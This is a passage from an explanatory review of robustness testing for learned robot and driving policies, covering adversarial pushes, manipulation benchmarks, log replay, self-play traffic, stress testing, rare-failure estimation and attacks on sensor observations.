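Two years later, Shi, Zhang, Miki and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, did look for weak points in the same controller. They used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to make the robot fall, within limits meant to keep its interference realistic. It could add up to 3° of error to the robot's estimate of its own orientation, command speeds of up to half a metre per second in any direction, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to the feet. None of these could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in a fiftieth of a second.

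No single kind of interference caused a fall, but any two together did. By combining false orientation readings with awkward commands, the adversary destabilised both the simulated and the real robot on flat ground. When the researchers reduced the orientation error to 2°, neither robot fell. They stopped the hardware tests just before the robot hit the floor, and do not report how many tests they ran.

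These results don't contradict the field record. The robot's real orientation error reached almost 3° while it walked on a flat indoor floor, so an error of that size is plausible. But a fall also required a particular sequence of errors combined with badly timed commands. Shi and colleagues call the risk of meeting such a failure in operation "non-negligible", but their experiments cannot establish this because they didn't measure how often such sequences occur.

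Shi and colleagues also compared adversarial search with random testing on a simpler reinforcement-learned policy. Four standard push tests, most with forces chosen at random, caused no falls in 1,000 simulated trials. An adversary with the same 100-newton limit on each axis made the robot fall every time. They then gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, and only three succeeded.

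Random pushes can miss a failure that an adversary would find. Suppose a robot falls only if the pushes match the direction of its sway for 20 steps in a row, and each trial offers one chance for this. If every push goes left or right at random, the chance of a fall in each trial is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so 1,000 trials would almost certainly miss it. An adversary that watches the sway can cause the fall on its first attempt.

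Random trials estimate how often a robot fails under a chosen mix of conditions, while a search looks for any failure within chosen limits. A company can use the failure rate to decide how many staff it needs to rescue fallen robots, but an engineer checking a controller for dangerous defects needs the search. A demonstration video can't replace either method. It shows only that the robot succeeded at least once, since viewers don't know how many attempts the makers filmed or how they chose the conditions.

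Shi and colleagues also retrained the ANYmal policy with the adversary in 5% of cases, after which new adversaries failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. In a separate demonstration, however, they trained a simpler policy against leftward pushes, and a second adversary quickly toppled it with pushes to the right. Their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

### How hard was the push?

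Researchers have often tested balance by shoving, kicking or poking the robot, which makes results hard to compare. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) instead used a compressed-air ram from injury research in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*. The ram had a moving mass of 6.4 kilograms, and its speed was repeatable to within 0.1 metres per second. They struck a Digit robot 36 times while it walked in place under three controllers. One of these used a planner trained by reinforcement learning and a conventional controller to carry out the plan.

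With the learned planner, Digit recovered from a ram's blow at 3.214 metres per second but fell after one at 3.216. With the manufacturer's controller, it fell after a blow at 3.89 but recovered from one at 4.23. Weng and colleagues did not determine why, but the ram hit the robot at different points in its step. The hardest push a robot has survived, or a video of a single push, is therefore a poor guide to its balance. A useful test needs repeated pushes at each strength.

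Recent simulation studies run many more trials. *RecoverFormer* (2026) pushed a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid from eight directions, and *iGPC* (2026) pushed a simulated humanoid that could grab a nearby rail. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles*, a recovery policy trained by reinforcement learning had to bring a Unitree H1-2 to its feet from positions such as kneeling or lying on its back.

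| Study | Disturbance or starting condition | Trials | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RecoverFormer* | 50–100 N for 0.1 s | 200 per force | 0% |
| *RecoverFormer* | 250–300 N for 0.1 s | 200 per force | under 32% |
| *iGPC*, using its own sensors | Sudden velocity change of 2.0–2.5 m/s | 512 | 4.88% |
| *iGPC*, using its own sensors | Sudden velocity change of 2.5–3.0 m/s | 512 | 17.19% |
| *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* | Squatting, kneeling, sitting or lying down | 10,000 | 6.6% |

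The push figures can be compared once they are in the same units. A 300-newton push lasting a tenth of a second delivers 30 newton-seconds, which changes the velocity of the 35-kilogram G1 by about 0.86 metres per second. This change is well below those from the pushes in *iGPC*. The tests also define failure differently. *RecoverFormer* requires the robot to stay within 45° of upright and stand steadily again within ten seconds, while *iGPC* counts a fall when the knees, pelvis, torso or head press on the ground. The rail also matters, since a version that used only its legs fell in 40.43% of the hardest trials.

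There is less hardware evidence for humanoids. *Booster Lab* (2026) struck a real Booster T1 with a 10-kilogram ball released from 1.3 metres and estimated an impulse of up to about 50 newton-seconds. The estimate is plausible because the ball would gain roughly that much momentum in falling that distance. The paper illustrates the test with photographs of the robot recovering, but a failure rate can't be calculated from them.

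### Rough ground and worn parts

Terrain is harder to search than pushes because it can take so many shapes, and an ordinary search may keep finding versions of the same fall. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) builds a collection of simulated terrains that make a controller fail in different ways, then uses it to improve controllers trained by reinforcement learning for two-legged and four-legged robots. The collection gives engineers several distinct defects to fix, but it doesn't show how often any of them would occur outdoors.

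Research on damaged robots has concentrated on distinct faults. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) cites work on quadrupeds with a locked leg, impaired joints or several failed joints. With gradual wear, by contrast, a gearbox may loosen over months while its motor runs hotter, and neither change is large enough to count as a fault. Engineers can test for this directly by repeating the same measured pushes and payloads as the robot accumulates working hours, without changing the policy. Replacing worn parts before each session would remove the effect being measured.

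### Robot arms and moved cameras

Disturbances to a robot arm are often changes a person would barely notice, such as a camera shifting slightly on its mount. Many recent manipulation policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models usually learn by imitating human demonstrations.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests robot policies on a simulated arm. It alters LIBERO, an existing set of tasks, by changing the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise or the arrangement of objects. According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark contains 10,030 variants, and policies attempt each one once per evaluation. The official protocol allows training only on the standard demonstrations, so the benchmark tests how well policies trained by imitation handle unfamiliar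 scenes.

The table gives success rates for two policies from *LIBERO-Plus* and two newer ones, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026).

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | *ΔWAM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8% | 56.4% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Arm's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| Wording | 23.0% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
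| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% | 82.1% | 58.4% |

Progress has been fast but uneven. *ΔWAM* succeeds in 98.2% of the original tasks and nearly always succeeds from a new starting pose, yet it does worse with rearranged objects than OpenVLA-OFT did a year earlier. Moving the camera makes tasks harder because it changes how the camera image relates to the correct arm movement. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* partly addresses this by describing movements in a local frame that depends on the current observation, rather than in fixed room coordinates.

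A single overall score can hide a severe weakness. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) came fourth of fourteen overall. Sensor noise lowered its success rate by half a percentage point, but moving the camera reduced the rate to 9.8%. The overall score also weights each kind of change by its number of variants, such as 1,599 for the camera and 1,076 for the background. These counts don't reflect how often each change would happen in a setting such as a warehouse.

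None of the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus alters the physics of the arm. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists motor delay, play in the gears, friction and contact among the hardest differences to remove between simulated and real robots. A policy could therefore score 100% on the benchmark and still drop objects when it controls a real arm.

### Learning and counting on real hardware

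Policies can also be trained on the robot itself instead of in a simulator. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one model both to control the arm and to estimate its progress on the task, and that estimate supplies the reward. People speed up training, for example by guiding the arm as it explores. On four real tasks, success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 practice episodes. Because the policy learned with the robot's actual motors and friction, it couldn't exploit errors in a simulator. But the result covers the tasks it practised, and doesn't show how the policy would perform with a moved camera or a worn gripper.

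*World-Gymnast* (2026) trains a policy by reinforcement learning inside a video model learned from recordings of real robots, then tests the policy on a real arm. It reports results up to 18 times better than imitation learning and up to twice as good as training in a conventional simulator. These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If they compare success rates, an 18-fold gain is possible only where imitation learning succeeded less than 6% of the time.

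Trials on real robots are expensive, so their design matters a great deal. Trial design is a prominent question for large behaviour models, which learn many tasks from demonstrations and are the subject of the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). In a fair comparison, engineers fix the number of trials in advance, alternate between policies so that a warm motor or fading battery doesn't favour one, and record every attempt, including those where an operator intervened. Ideally, the person who places the objects and judges success doesn't know which policy is running.

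Limiting tests to protect the robot can also distort the results. Weng and colleagues increased the ram's pressure gradually and stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row. The controller with the learned planner therefore received only 9 blows, compared with 13 and 14 for the others. Comparing the percentage of blows that caused falls would be misleading, because the controllers did not face the same set of blows.

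*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that a humanoid approached and opened a push door in 11 of 11 trials and a pull door in 12 of 12. The researchers didn't repeat the full walk through the doorway because the walking control wasn't working well enough and might have damaged the robot. A longer account under the same title adds that they aimed for at least ten push-door trials, lost count and kept going, all with one laboratory door on one night. These trials are good evidence that the robot could open that door repeatedly. One attempt at each of eleven different doors would reveal more about its ability to open doors in general, even if some attempts failed.

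## How are driving policies tested before they reach public roads?

Before a driving policy carries passengers, developers test it on recordings of past drives, in simulated traffic, on closed tracks, and on public roads with a person ready to take over. They have to find most failures in simulation, where the results depend on how the simulated drivers and pedestrians behave, as well as on the physics.

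### Replaying recorded drives

Logs are recordings of real trips that give the position of each nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian several times a second. In an open-loop test, the policy proposes a move at each recorded moment, and engineers measure how far it is from what the human driver did. The proposal doesn't affect the next moment, so a policy that steers ten centimetres towards the kerb at every step never gets closer to it, because the test returns the car to its recorded position each time. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared open-loop scores with closed-loop results for a range of planners, the programs that choose a car's path, and found almost no correlation.

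In log replay, the tested car follows its policy while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan driving benchmark, explains that the simulation quickly diverges once the tested car departs from its own recorded movements. nuPlan can make other vehicles react to the tested car, but it still replays pedestrians and cyclists because their behaviour is hard to model.

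A test that replays a recorded drive can count a collision against a policy for driving more cautiously than the human did. In a hypothetical log, a human driver travels at 10 metres per second and passes a crossing 50 metres ahead after five seconds. A pedestrian lets the car go by and steps out at six seconds. A policy that drives at 8 metres per second is still 2 metres short of the crossing at that point, and the replayed pedestrian still steps out. Even braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 4 metres to stop, so the test records a collision, although a real pedestrian would have waited another moment.

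Replay can also hide danger. If a policy passes within a few centimetres of a replayed cyclist, the cyclist rides on as recorded, whereas a real one might swerve or fall.

These errors can account for most of the failures in a test. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, examined all 15 collisions that their policy had in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. In four, a pedestrian who couldn't react walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action. Nine came from faulty data, such as another road user appearing inside the car's outline, and two from other vehicles breaking traffic-light rules. The researchers were judging their own policy, but they published videos of the failures so that others can check.

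Log replay was also the test for an early combination of imitation and reinforcement learning on large amounts of real driving data. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study led by Waymo, trained policies on over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their objective was

max over π of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] + λE[log π(a | s)].

The first part is the usual discounted reward, which here penalised coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The second part increases when the policy gives a high probability to the action a that the human took in situation s, and λ sets the weight of this part. Both parts guide the policy where demonstrations are plentiful, but in unfamiliar situations the policy relies mainly on the reward.

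The table gives the percentage of ten-second segments in which the vehicle had a collision or left the road. All four methods trained on the hardest tenth of the data, as ranked by a model that predicted collisions and near misses.

| Method | Hardest 1% of segments | All segments | Progress relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, open-loop | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation, closed-loop | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
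| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Combined | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. Across all segments it had no advantage, and it covered less of the route, so part of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety.

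The researchers also classified 40 failures from the combined method and 40 from closed-loop imitation. A replayed road user hit a car that had left its logged path in 15 of the combined method's failures and 6 of the imitation failures. Replay therefore puts policies that drive differently from the recorded human at a disadvantage, even when the difference is harmless. Some differences can be dangerous, though, since a car that stops for no reason in an intersection may also get hit from behind in real traffic.

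### Traffic that reacts

To avoid these false collisions, engineers can give each simulated vehicle its own driving rule. A common one is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which sets a vehicle's acceleration to

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²],

where v is its speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap it tries to keep. The constant a is its maximum acceleration, and δ controls how acceleration tapers off near the desired speed. If another car cuts in and halves the desired gap, the last term becomes 4 and the vehicle brakes at 3a or more. IDM drivers are therefore predictable and cooperative. A policy that trains among them can learn to push in, because somebody always brakes.

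Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that a standard nuPlan test set is too easy, since a planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions comes close to solving it. They selected 1,000 harder scenarios from Waymo's recordings, with merges, blocked lanes and dense traffic, and tested planners among several kinds of simulated driver. A planner scored zero on any scenario in which it caused a collision, left the road or missed its goal.

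| Planner | IDM traffic | Self-play traffic | Traffic imitating humans | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 24.0 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| Learned by self-play | 46.7 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| Rules plus learned policy | 48.5 | 59.4 | 54.1 | 41.7 |

The self-play planner scored highest when the surrounding drivers were controlled by the kind of policy it had trained with, which Distelzweig and colleagues interpret as overfitting to its training opponents. Some of its drop in other traffic must have another cause, since the rule-based planner also scored lower in IDM and replayed traffic. The results in traffic that imitates humans are better evidence of overfitting, because the rule-based planner scored about a point higher there than in self-play traffic, while the self-play planner scored 11 points lower.

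Their hybrid uses the rule-based planner whenever it can find an acceptable path, and the learned policy otherwise. In all four kinds of traffic, the hybrid scored higher than the learned policy or within 0.2 points of it. Its scores are still far below the near-perfect results common on the older test.

### Self-play at scale

One response to training traffic that lacks variety is to train among a much wider range of drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple did this in a simulator called Gigaflow. Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share a map, and one neural network controls them all. Each road user receives different reward weights, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights and a few drive against traffic. No road user can see another's weights, so the policy has to cope with drivers whose intentions it doesn't know.

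The full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine. At the stated rate of less than $5 per million kilometres, it cost under $8,000. Training used no human driving data. Without further tuning, the policy beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks: CARLA, which uses hand-designed scenarios, and nuPlan and Waymax, which start from recordings of real driving. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the researchers judged five of those collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

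The paper also reports over 3 million kilometres between incidents. In that test, every other driver was a copy of the same policy with its reward weights set to prioritise safety, and the researchers had reduced the random variation in how vehicles moved. The result shows that these policies drive very reliably among themselves, but it can't be compared directly with human crash rates because the traffic was different. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception, so the policy received the positions of nearby road users instead of camera images.

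Sisask and colleagues tried the same approach on a map of a real city, Tartu in Estonia, and got much weaker results. Their CARLA driving scores ranged from 17 to 30, against 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. Their networks were about a tenth the size and trained on at most 630 years of driving. The maps and network designs also differed, so this isn't a clean replication. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations. In about 16% of them, the policy had used the oncoming lane to get round the stop line, because the training simulator penalised only crossing the line. Most of the others came from CARLA's stricter rule, which also counts a violation when a car has passed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction by the time the light turns red.

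Moving to a second simulator also showed that some policies depended on the exact controls they were trained with. When Sisask and colleagues tested their policies in CARLA, the policies steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. To prevent this, the researchers had to vary the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training, without giving the policy information about the variation.

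Later work leaves it unclear how much self-play itself contributes. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that trained alone among recorded and rule-based traffic with policies that also controlled up to ten of the vehicles around them. Average results were similar, even though the self-play versions had twice as many training updates. *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for driving as a model of human drivers predicts, to keep self-play policies close to human habits.

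*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that drive from camera images. As with the ANYmal controller, a student policy learns to imitate a teacher that has privileged information, in this case in situations that arise from the student's own driving. In one comparison, the student reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than a policy that learned from images by reinforcement learning alone. The vehicles in this training react to one another, but the pedestrians and cyclists still replay recorded movements.

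### Generated scenarios and the search for likely failures

Recordings contain few emergencies, so engineers also generate scenarios. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each unfamiliar CARLA scenario with a familiar one that has the same location and traffic. If a policy passes the familiar version and fails the unfamiliar one, the unfamiliar element is the likely cause. Without the pairing, a low score could just as well come from a difficult junction.

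Generated scenarios can show that a failure is possible, but a developer with hundreds of them needs to know which to fix first. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable ones. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, developed it on a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions between aircraft. The method treats the search as a Markov decision process in which an adversary chooses the disturbances, such as a pedestrian's next step or an error in a sensor reading. A probability model says how likely each disturbance is. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the disturbances in one run, then

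log P(run) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂) + …

The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, the form of objective that reinforcement learning maximises. The adversary's reward is the log-probability of each disturbance, minus a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. A crash that takes three disturbances with a chance of one in ten each (one in 1,000 together) therefore scores higher than a crash that takes a single disturbance with a chance of one in 10,000. The search that toppled the ANYmal robot limited the size of the disturbances but did not rank them by probability.

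The adversary needs only a simulator to run the tested system in, so the system can remain a black box. Lee also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not another, which would suit a developer comparing a new release with the last. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and showed that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than an older tree-search method, with less computation.

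Even a likely crash may be of little use to engineers. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original stress-testing method tended to find unavoidable crashes and to return the same kind repeatedly. When the researchers added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures.

Even a perfect search would not give the overall failure rate. The most probable path to a crash might have a chance of one in a million. If another 10,000 paths each have a chance of one in a billion, together they are ten times as likely as the most probable path.

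### Estimating a rare failure rate

To measure the total rate, engineers can run many ordinary scenarios and count. If each fails independently with probability p, then after n runs the estimated rate has a relative standard error of

√((1 − p) / (np)),

which is close to 1/√(np) when p is small. Bringing it down to 10% requires np to be about 100, or roughly 100 failures. At one failure per million scenarios, that takes about 100 million runs.

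Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. The engineers draw scenarios from an altered distribution q in place of the natural distribution P. They give each failure x the weight

W(x) = P(x) / q(x),

add up the weights and divide by the number of runs. If q raises the failure rate to one in a hundred and all failures have equal weights, each weight is one in 10,000. About 10,000 runs then produce 100 failures, and the estimate is 100 × (1/10,000) ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. The precision is the same as before for a ten-thousandth of the work.

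Choosing q is hard. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), simulated cars mostly drive normally while a trained network decides when one of them should make a dangerous move. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to train such a network because nearly all moments in traffic are uneventful and contain no information about crashes. The researchers removed those moments, which made up 99.78% of the steps on a two-lane highway, and joined the critical ones together.

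Ordinary simulation needed 190 million tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while the trained environment needed an average of about 91,000. Crashes occurred in 3.21 of every 1,000 tests in the trained environment, compared with 1.58 of every 10 million in ordinary simulation. At that higher rate, about 9,400 tests would have been enough if every crash had carried equal weight in the estimate (taking the 30% as a 90% confidence interval). The additional tests were probably needed because the weights were unequal, and a few heavily weighted crashes can change the estimate substantially.

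Wrong weights are a more serious problem than unequal ones. Each run's weight is a product of ratios, one per step, and P comes from a model of how people drive. If that model makes each of ten crucial manoeuvres 10% too likely, the weight is too high by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. An estimate built on such weights is wrong by the same factor, and more runs narrow its error bars without correcting it.

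Leaving out a type of failure has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too low. The estimate is unbiased only if q gives a nonzero probability to every crash that could occur under P. If half of all real failures involve pedestrians, the altered simulation has no pedestrians, and the true failure rate is one in a million, the estimate settles at one in two million. The error bars don't show that anything is missing.

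Including a few pedestrians in the altered simulation may not help much. Suppose it produces the pedestrian failures once in a million runs, so each has a weight of 0.5. In 10,000 runs there is a 99% chance of seeing none, in which case the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single failure adds 0.5 ÷ 10,000 to the estimate, which is 50 times the true rate. The estimates would average out to the true rate if the experiment were repeated endlessly, but developers can repeat it only a limited number of times.

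Feng and colleagues' own final estimate of the crash rate was too low when their network trained on tests it had chosen, even though more and more of those tests ended in crashes. They corrected this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed rule. Their environment mainly varied vehicle movements and road layout, so its crash rates don't account for weather.

### Test tracks and supervised driving

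Closed-track tests include the effects of a real car's brakes, tyres and computer delays. Feng and colleagues tested a Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two tracks in Michigan. The car reacted to traffic simulated by software, so collisions caused no damage. Their estimates reached the 30% precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculate that ordinary testing would have taken over 20 million tests on each track.

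So few tests are enough only if many of them end in a crash. The formula implies that at least a fifth of the 117 tests did, so the estimate may be based on as few as 24 virtual crashes. The estimate also depends on the same traffic model and weights as the simulation. Track tests measure how the real car steers and brakes in an emergency, but not how well its sensors detect other cars, because those cars are virtual. Developers can test detection with dummies and professional drivers, but these follow a plan, unlike people on public roads.

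Supervised driving on public roads adds real people, who react to the car in ways nobody scripted. But the safety driver takes over when danger appears, and so prevents the event that the test was meant to measure. Takeovers, or disengagements, are a poor substitute for crashes. A nervous supervisor intervenes early and often, while a late intervention may hide a serious fault behind a single count. Feng and colleagues cite a rate of about one per 50,000 miles from California's 2021 reports and acknowledge that critics consider the statistic biased. (Crash rates after the supervisor has left the car raise separate questions about how many miles are enough.)

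Developers can continue the drive in simulation to estimate what would have happened without the takeover. The estimate's accuracy depends on how realistically the traffic model simulates other road users' responses.

### World models as simulators

Since about 2025, developers have increasingly tested policies with world models, which are neural networks trained on recordings to generate what a car's sensors would show next. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a simulation that starts with a recording of the moments before an event. In each pass through the loop, the policy chooses a path, a simulator moves the car along it, and the world model generates the next camera images. Engineers can use this to reproduce a failure from the road and check whether a new version of the policy avoids it.

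Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general video-based model from Google DeepMind, and adapted it to generate lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, add road users, or send the car down a route it never took. The company's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from recorded images produce flawed images when the car strays far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded the missing parts. Waymo says its model remains realistic there, but gives no measurements of how closely the generated scenes match real ones. Such measurements would be hard to get for events its fleet has never encountered, such as an elephant in the road, and these are the events for which developers most need a simulator.

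Some developers now also train policies inside these world models. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in its world model lowered collision rates and let the policy complete more scenarios in a test on 1,000 simulated scenes. *X-World 1.6* reports that internal road testers noticed better driving after similar training, but gives no numbers. Such gains are weak evidence until someone measures them on a road, because a policy can exploit errors in a world model, as the ANYmal policy exploited badly modelled stairs.

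Simulation speed is still a limit. *ZYT-World* (2026) uses two GPUs to generate four frames a second for a car with seven cameras. At that rate, a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 3.75 metres between frames. Running the simulation slower than real time produces more frames per simulated second, but each kilometre then takes more computing time, and finding rare failures requires simulating a great many kilometres.

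### Checking the simulator

Researchers can check a simulator directly by giving a policy real and simulated versions of the same view and comparing its decisions. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) did this for a world-model simulator. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the choice to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of frames. The planner makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, so if the disagreements were spread evenly, the choice to go or stop would differ about once a minute. Comparing single frames also doesn't measure how errors build up when each generated image depends on earlier ones.

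Another check is to run the whole drive both in reality and in simulation. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran the same driving system three times in reality, three times in a conventional simulator and three times in a simulator whose images came from a reconstruction of the real scene. The system failed every time in the conventional simulator, but with the reconstructed images it always finished and stayed closer to the real car's path. Unrealistic images can therefore make a sound policy look bad. Three runs are very few, though, since a system that finished only half the time would still finish three in a row one time in eight.

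Lambertenghi (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared several stages of testing between software and road, using a small-scale vehicle indoors. Mixing real and simulated sensing made perception more realistic than pure simulation did, without compromising safety or control. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a research review, explicitly avoids assuming that more real hardware always means better evidence. A developer may learn less about merging from a real car on a track with badly modelled traffic than from a good traffic simulation with no car at all. The review also allows for studies that do not explicitly check the simulator against anything.

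How accurate a simulator has to be depends on its use. For example, a simulator might show two policies crashing two and four times per million kilometres when their real rates are 20 and 40. It ranks the policies correctly, so a developer can use it to choose between them, but it understates both crash rates by a factor of ten, which makes them misleading as evidence of safety.

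## How much do noisy or manipulated sensors degrade a policy?

Unlike a policy in Gigaflow, a real car has to estimate the positions of nearby road users from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and other sensors, all of which produce errors. The harm depends on how large the errors are, how long they last and whether they push the policy towards a bad action.

### Noise, corruption and deliberate errors

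Random noise changes unpredictably from one reading to the next. A sensor 20 metres from a wall might read 20.1 metres, then 19.8, then 20.0, so the errors partly cancel over time.

Natural corruption comes from the weather or a sensor fault, such as rain, glare, dirt on a lens, a dead camera or late images. If images arrive 0.2 seconds late, a car approaching at 15 metres per second is 3 metres closer than it appears. Natural corruption often lasts for many readings and can affect much of the view at once, so averaging doesn't remove it.

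Deliberate errors are chosen to make the policy act badly. Researchers use them to study tampering and also to look for the worst case, as Shi and colleagues did when they searched for ways to topple a walking robot.

Most papers allow only small deliberate errors. If s is the list of numbers that the policy should receive, the adversary may replace it with any list ŝ in the set

B(s) = {ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every i}.

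Researchers usually rescale sensor readings before changing them by up to ε, so the same ε can allow very different physical errors. If distances from 0 to 200 metres are rescaled to numbers from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 allows an error of up to 10 metres.

Errors chosen by an adversary do far more damage than random errors of the same size. Suppose a policy sets a car's acceleration by adding up 26 readings with equal weight. An adversary who can change each reading by up to ε can push them all in the same direction and shift the total by 26ε. If each error is a random number between −ε and ε, most of the errors cancel and the typical shift is about 3ε.

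### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, built such an adversary into the Markov decision process. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the policy a false state ν(s) from the allowed set B(s), and the policy chooses its action based on ν(s). The next state depends on that action and the true state s. In a robust Markov decision process, the observations are accurate but the transition probabilities change. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the two, since researchers use "robust reinforcement learning" for both.

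For a fixed policy π, the value under the strongest adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the second sum runs over next states s′. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side finds this value, as with the ordinary Bellman equation. Finding the best policy is harder. An ordinary decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that with false observations, a policy that acts partly at random can beat every deterministic one, and that sometimes no policy is best in every state. In their three-state example, the adversary makes the normally optimal policy choose wrongly everywhere and earn nothing. A policy that acts at random still earns something because it ignores what it sees.

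They also prove a limit on the damage:

largest loss of value ≤ α × max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)).

D measures how much the false observation changes the policy's action probabilities, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. A policy that acts almost identically across B(s) therefore can't lose much value. But with γ at 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, while no two policies can differ in value by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if D stays below about 0.01. Its practical use is to motivate a training penalty on policies whose action probabilities change within B(s).

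The table gives average rewards for ordinary PPO and one version of PPO with this penalty, on three simulated robots. Random errors and attacks had the same limit ε.

| Robot | Training | No errors | Random errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, ε = 0.075 | Ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| | With penalty | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Two-legged walker, ε = 0.05 | Ordinary | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
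| | With penalty | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid, ε = 0.075 | Ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| | With penalty | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Random errors reduced the ordinary policies' reward by at most 8%, whereas the strongest attacks reduced it by 77% to 83%. The attacks used full knowledge of the policy's network, so they indicate what could go wrong rather than the likely effect of rain. Simply attacking the policy during training did not help. A hopper trained under attack half the time received a reward of only 174 even without interference.

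### How a small error grows

Suppose false readings make a car accelerate 0.5 metres per second squared too hard for three seconds. It ends up 1.5 metres per second too fast and 2.25 metres too far forward. If the error instead changes direction at random ten times a second, the car's speed is typically off by about 0.3 metres per second and its position by about half a metre.

A policy can correct a brief error if the next readings give its true speed and position, but not if the car has already pulled out in front of oncoming traffic. Some policies keep a memory of earlier observations, so one bad image can affect their decisions after the sensor has recovered.

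*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested policies in a simulated left turn across traffic while an adversary altered their observations over many steps. Each resulting change in acceleration might have had no immediate effect, but together the changes moved the car into danger. Four of the five policies in the recorded trace collided around steps 15 to 20, while crossing the junction.

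### Driving with false readings

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested random noise in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*. They trained policies in the MetaDrive simulator on scenarios from Waymo's open data, with reactive traffic. They added Gaussian noise to the 120 numbers that stood in for lidar, using 500 validation scenarios at each noise level.

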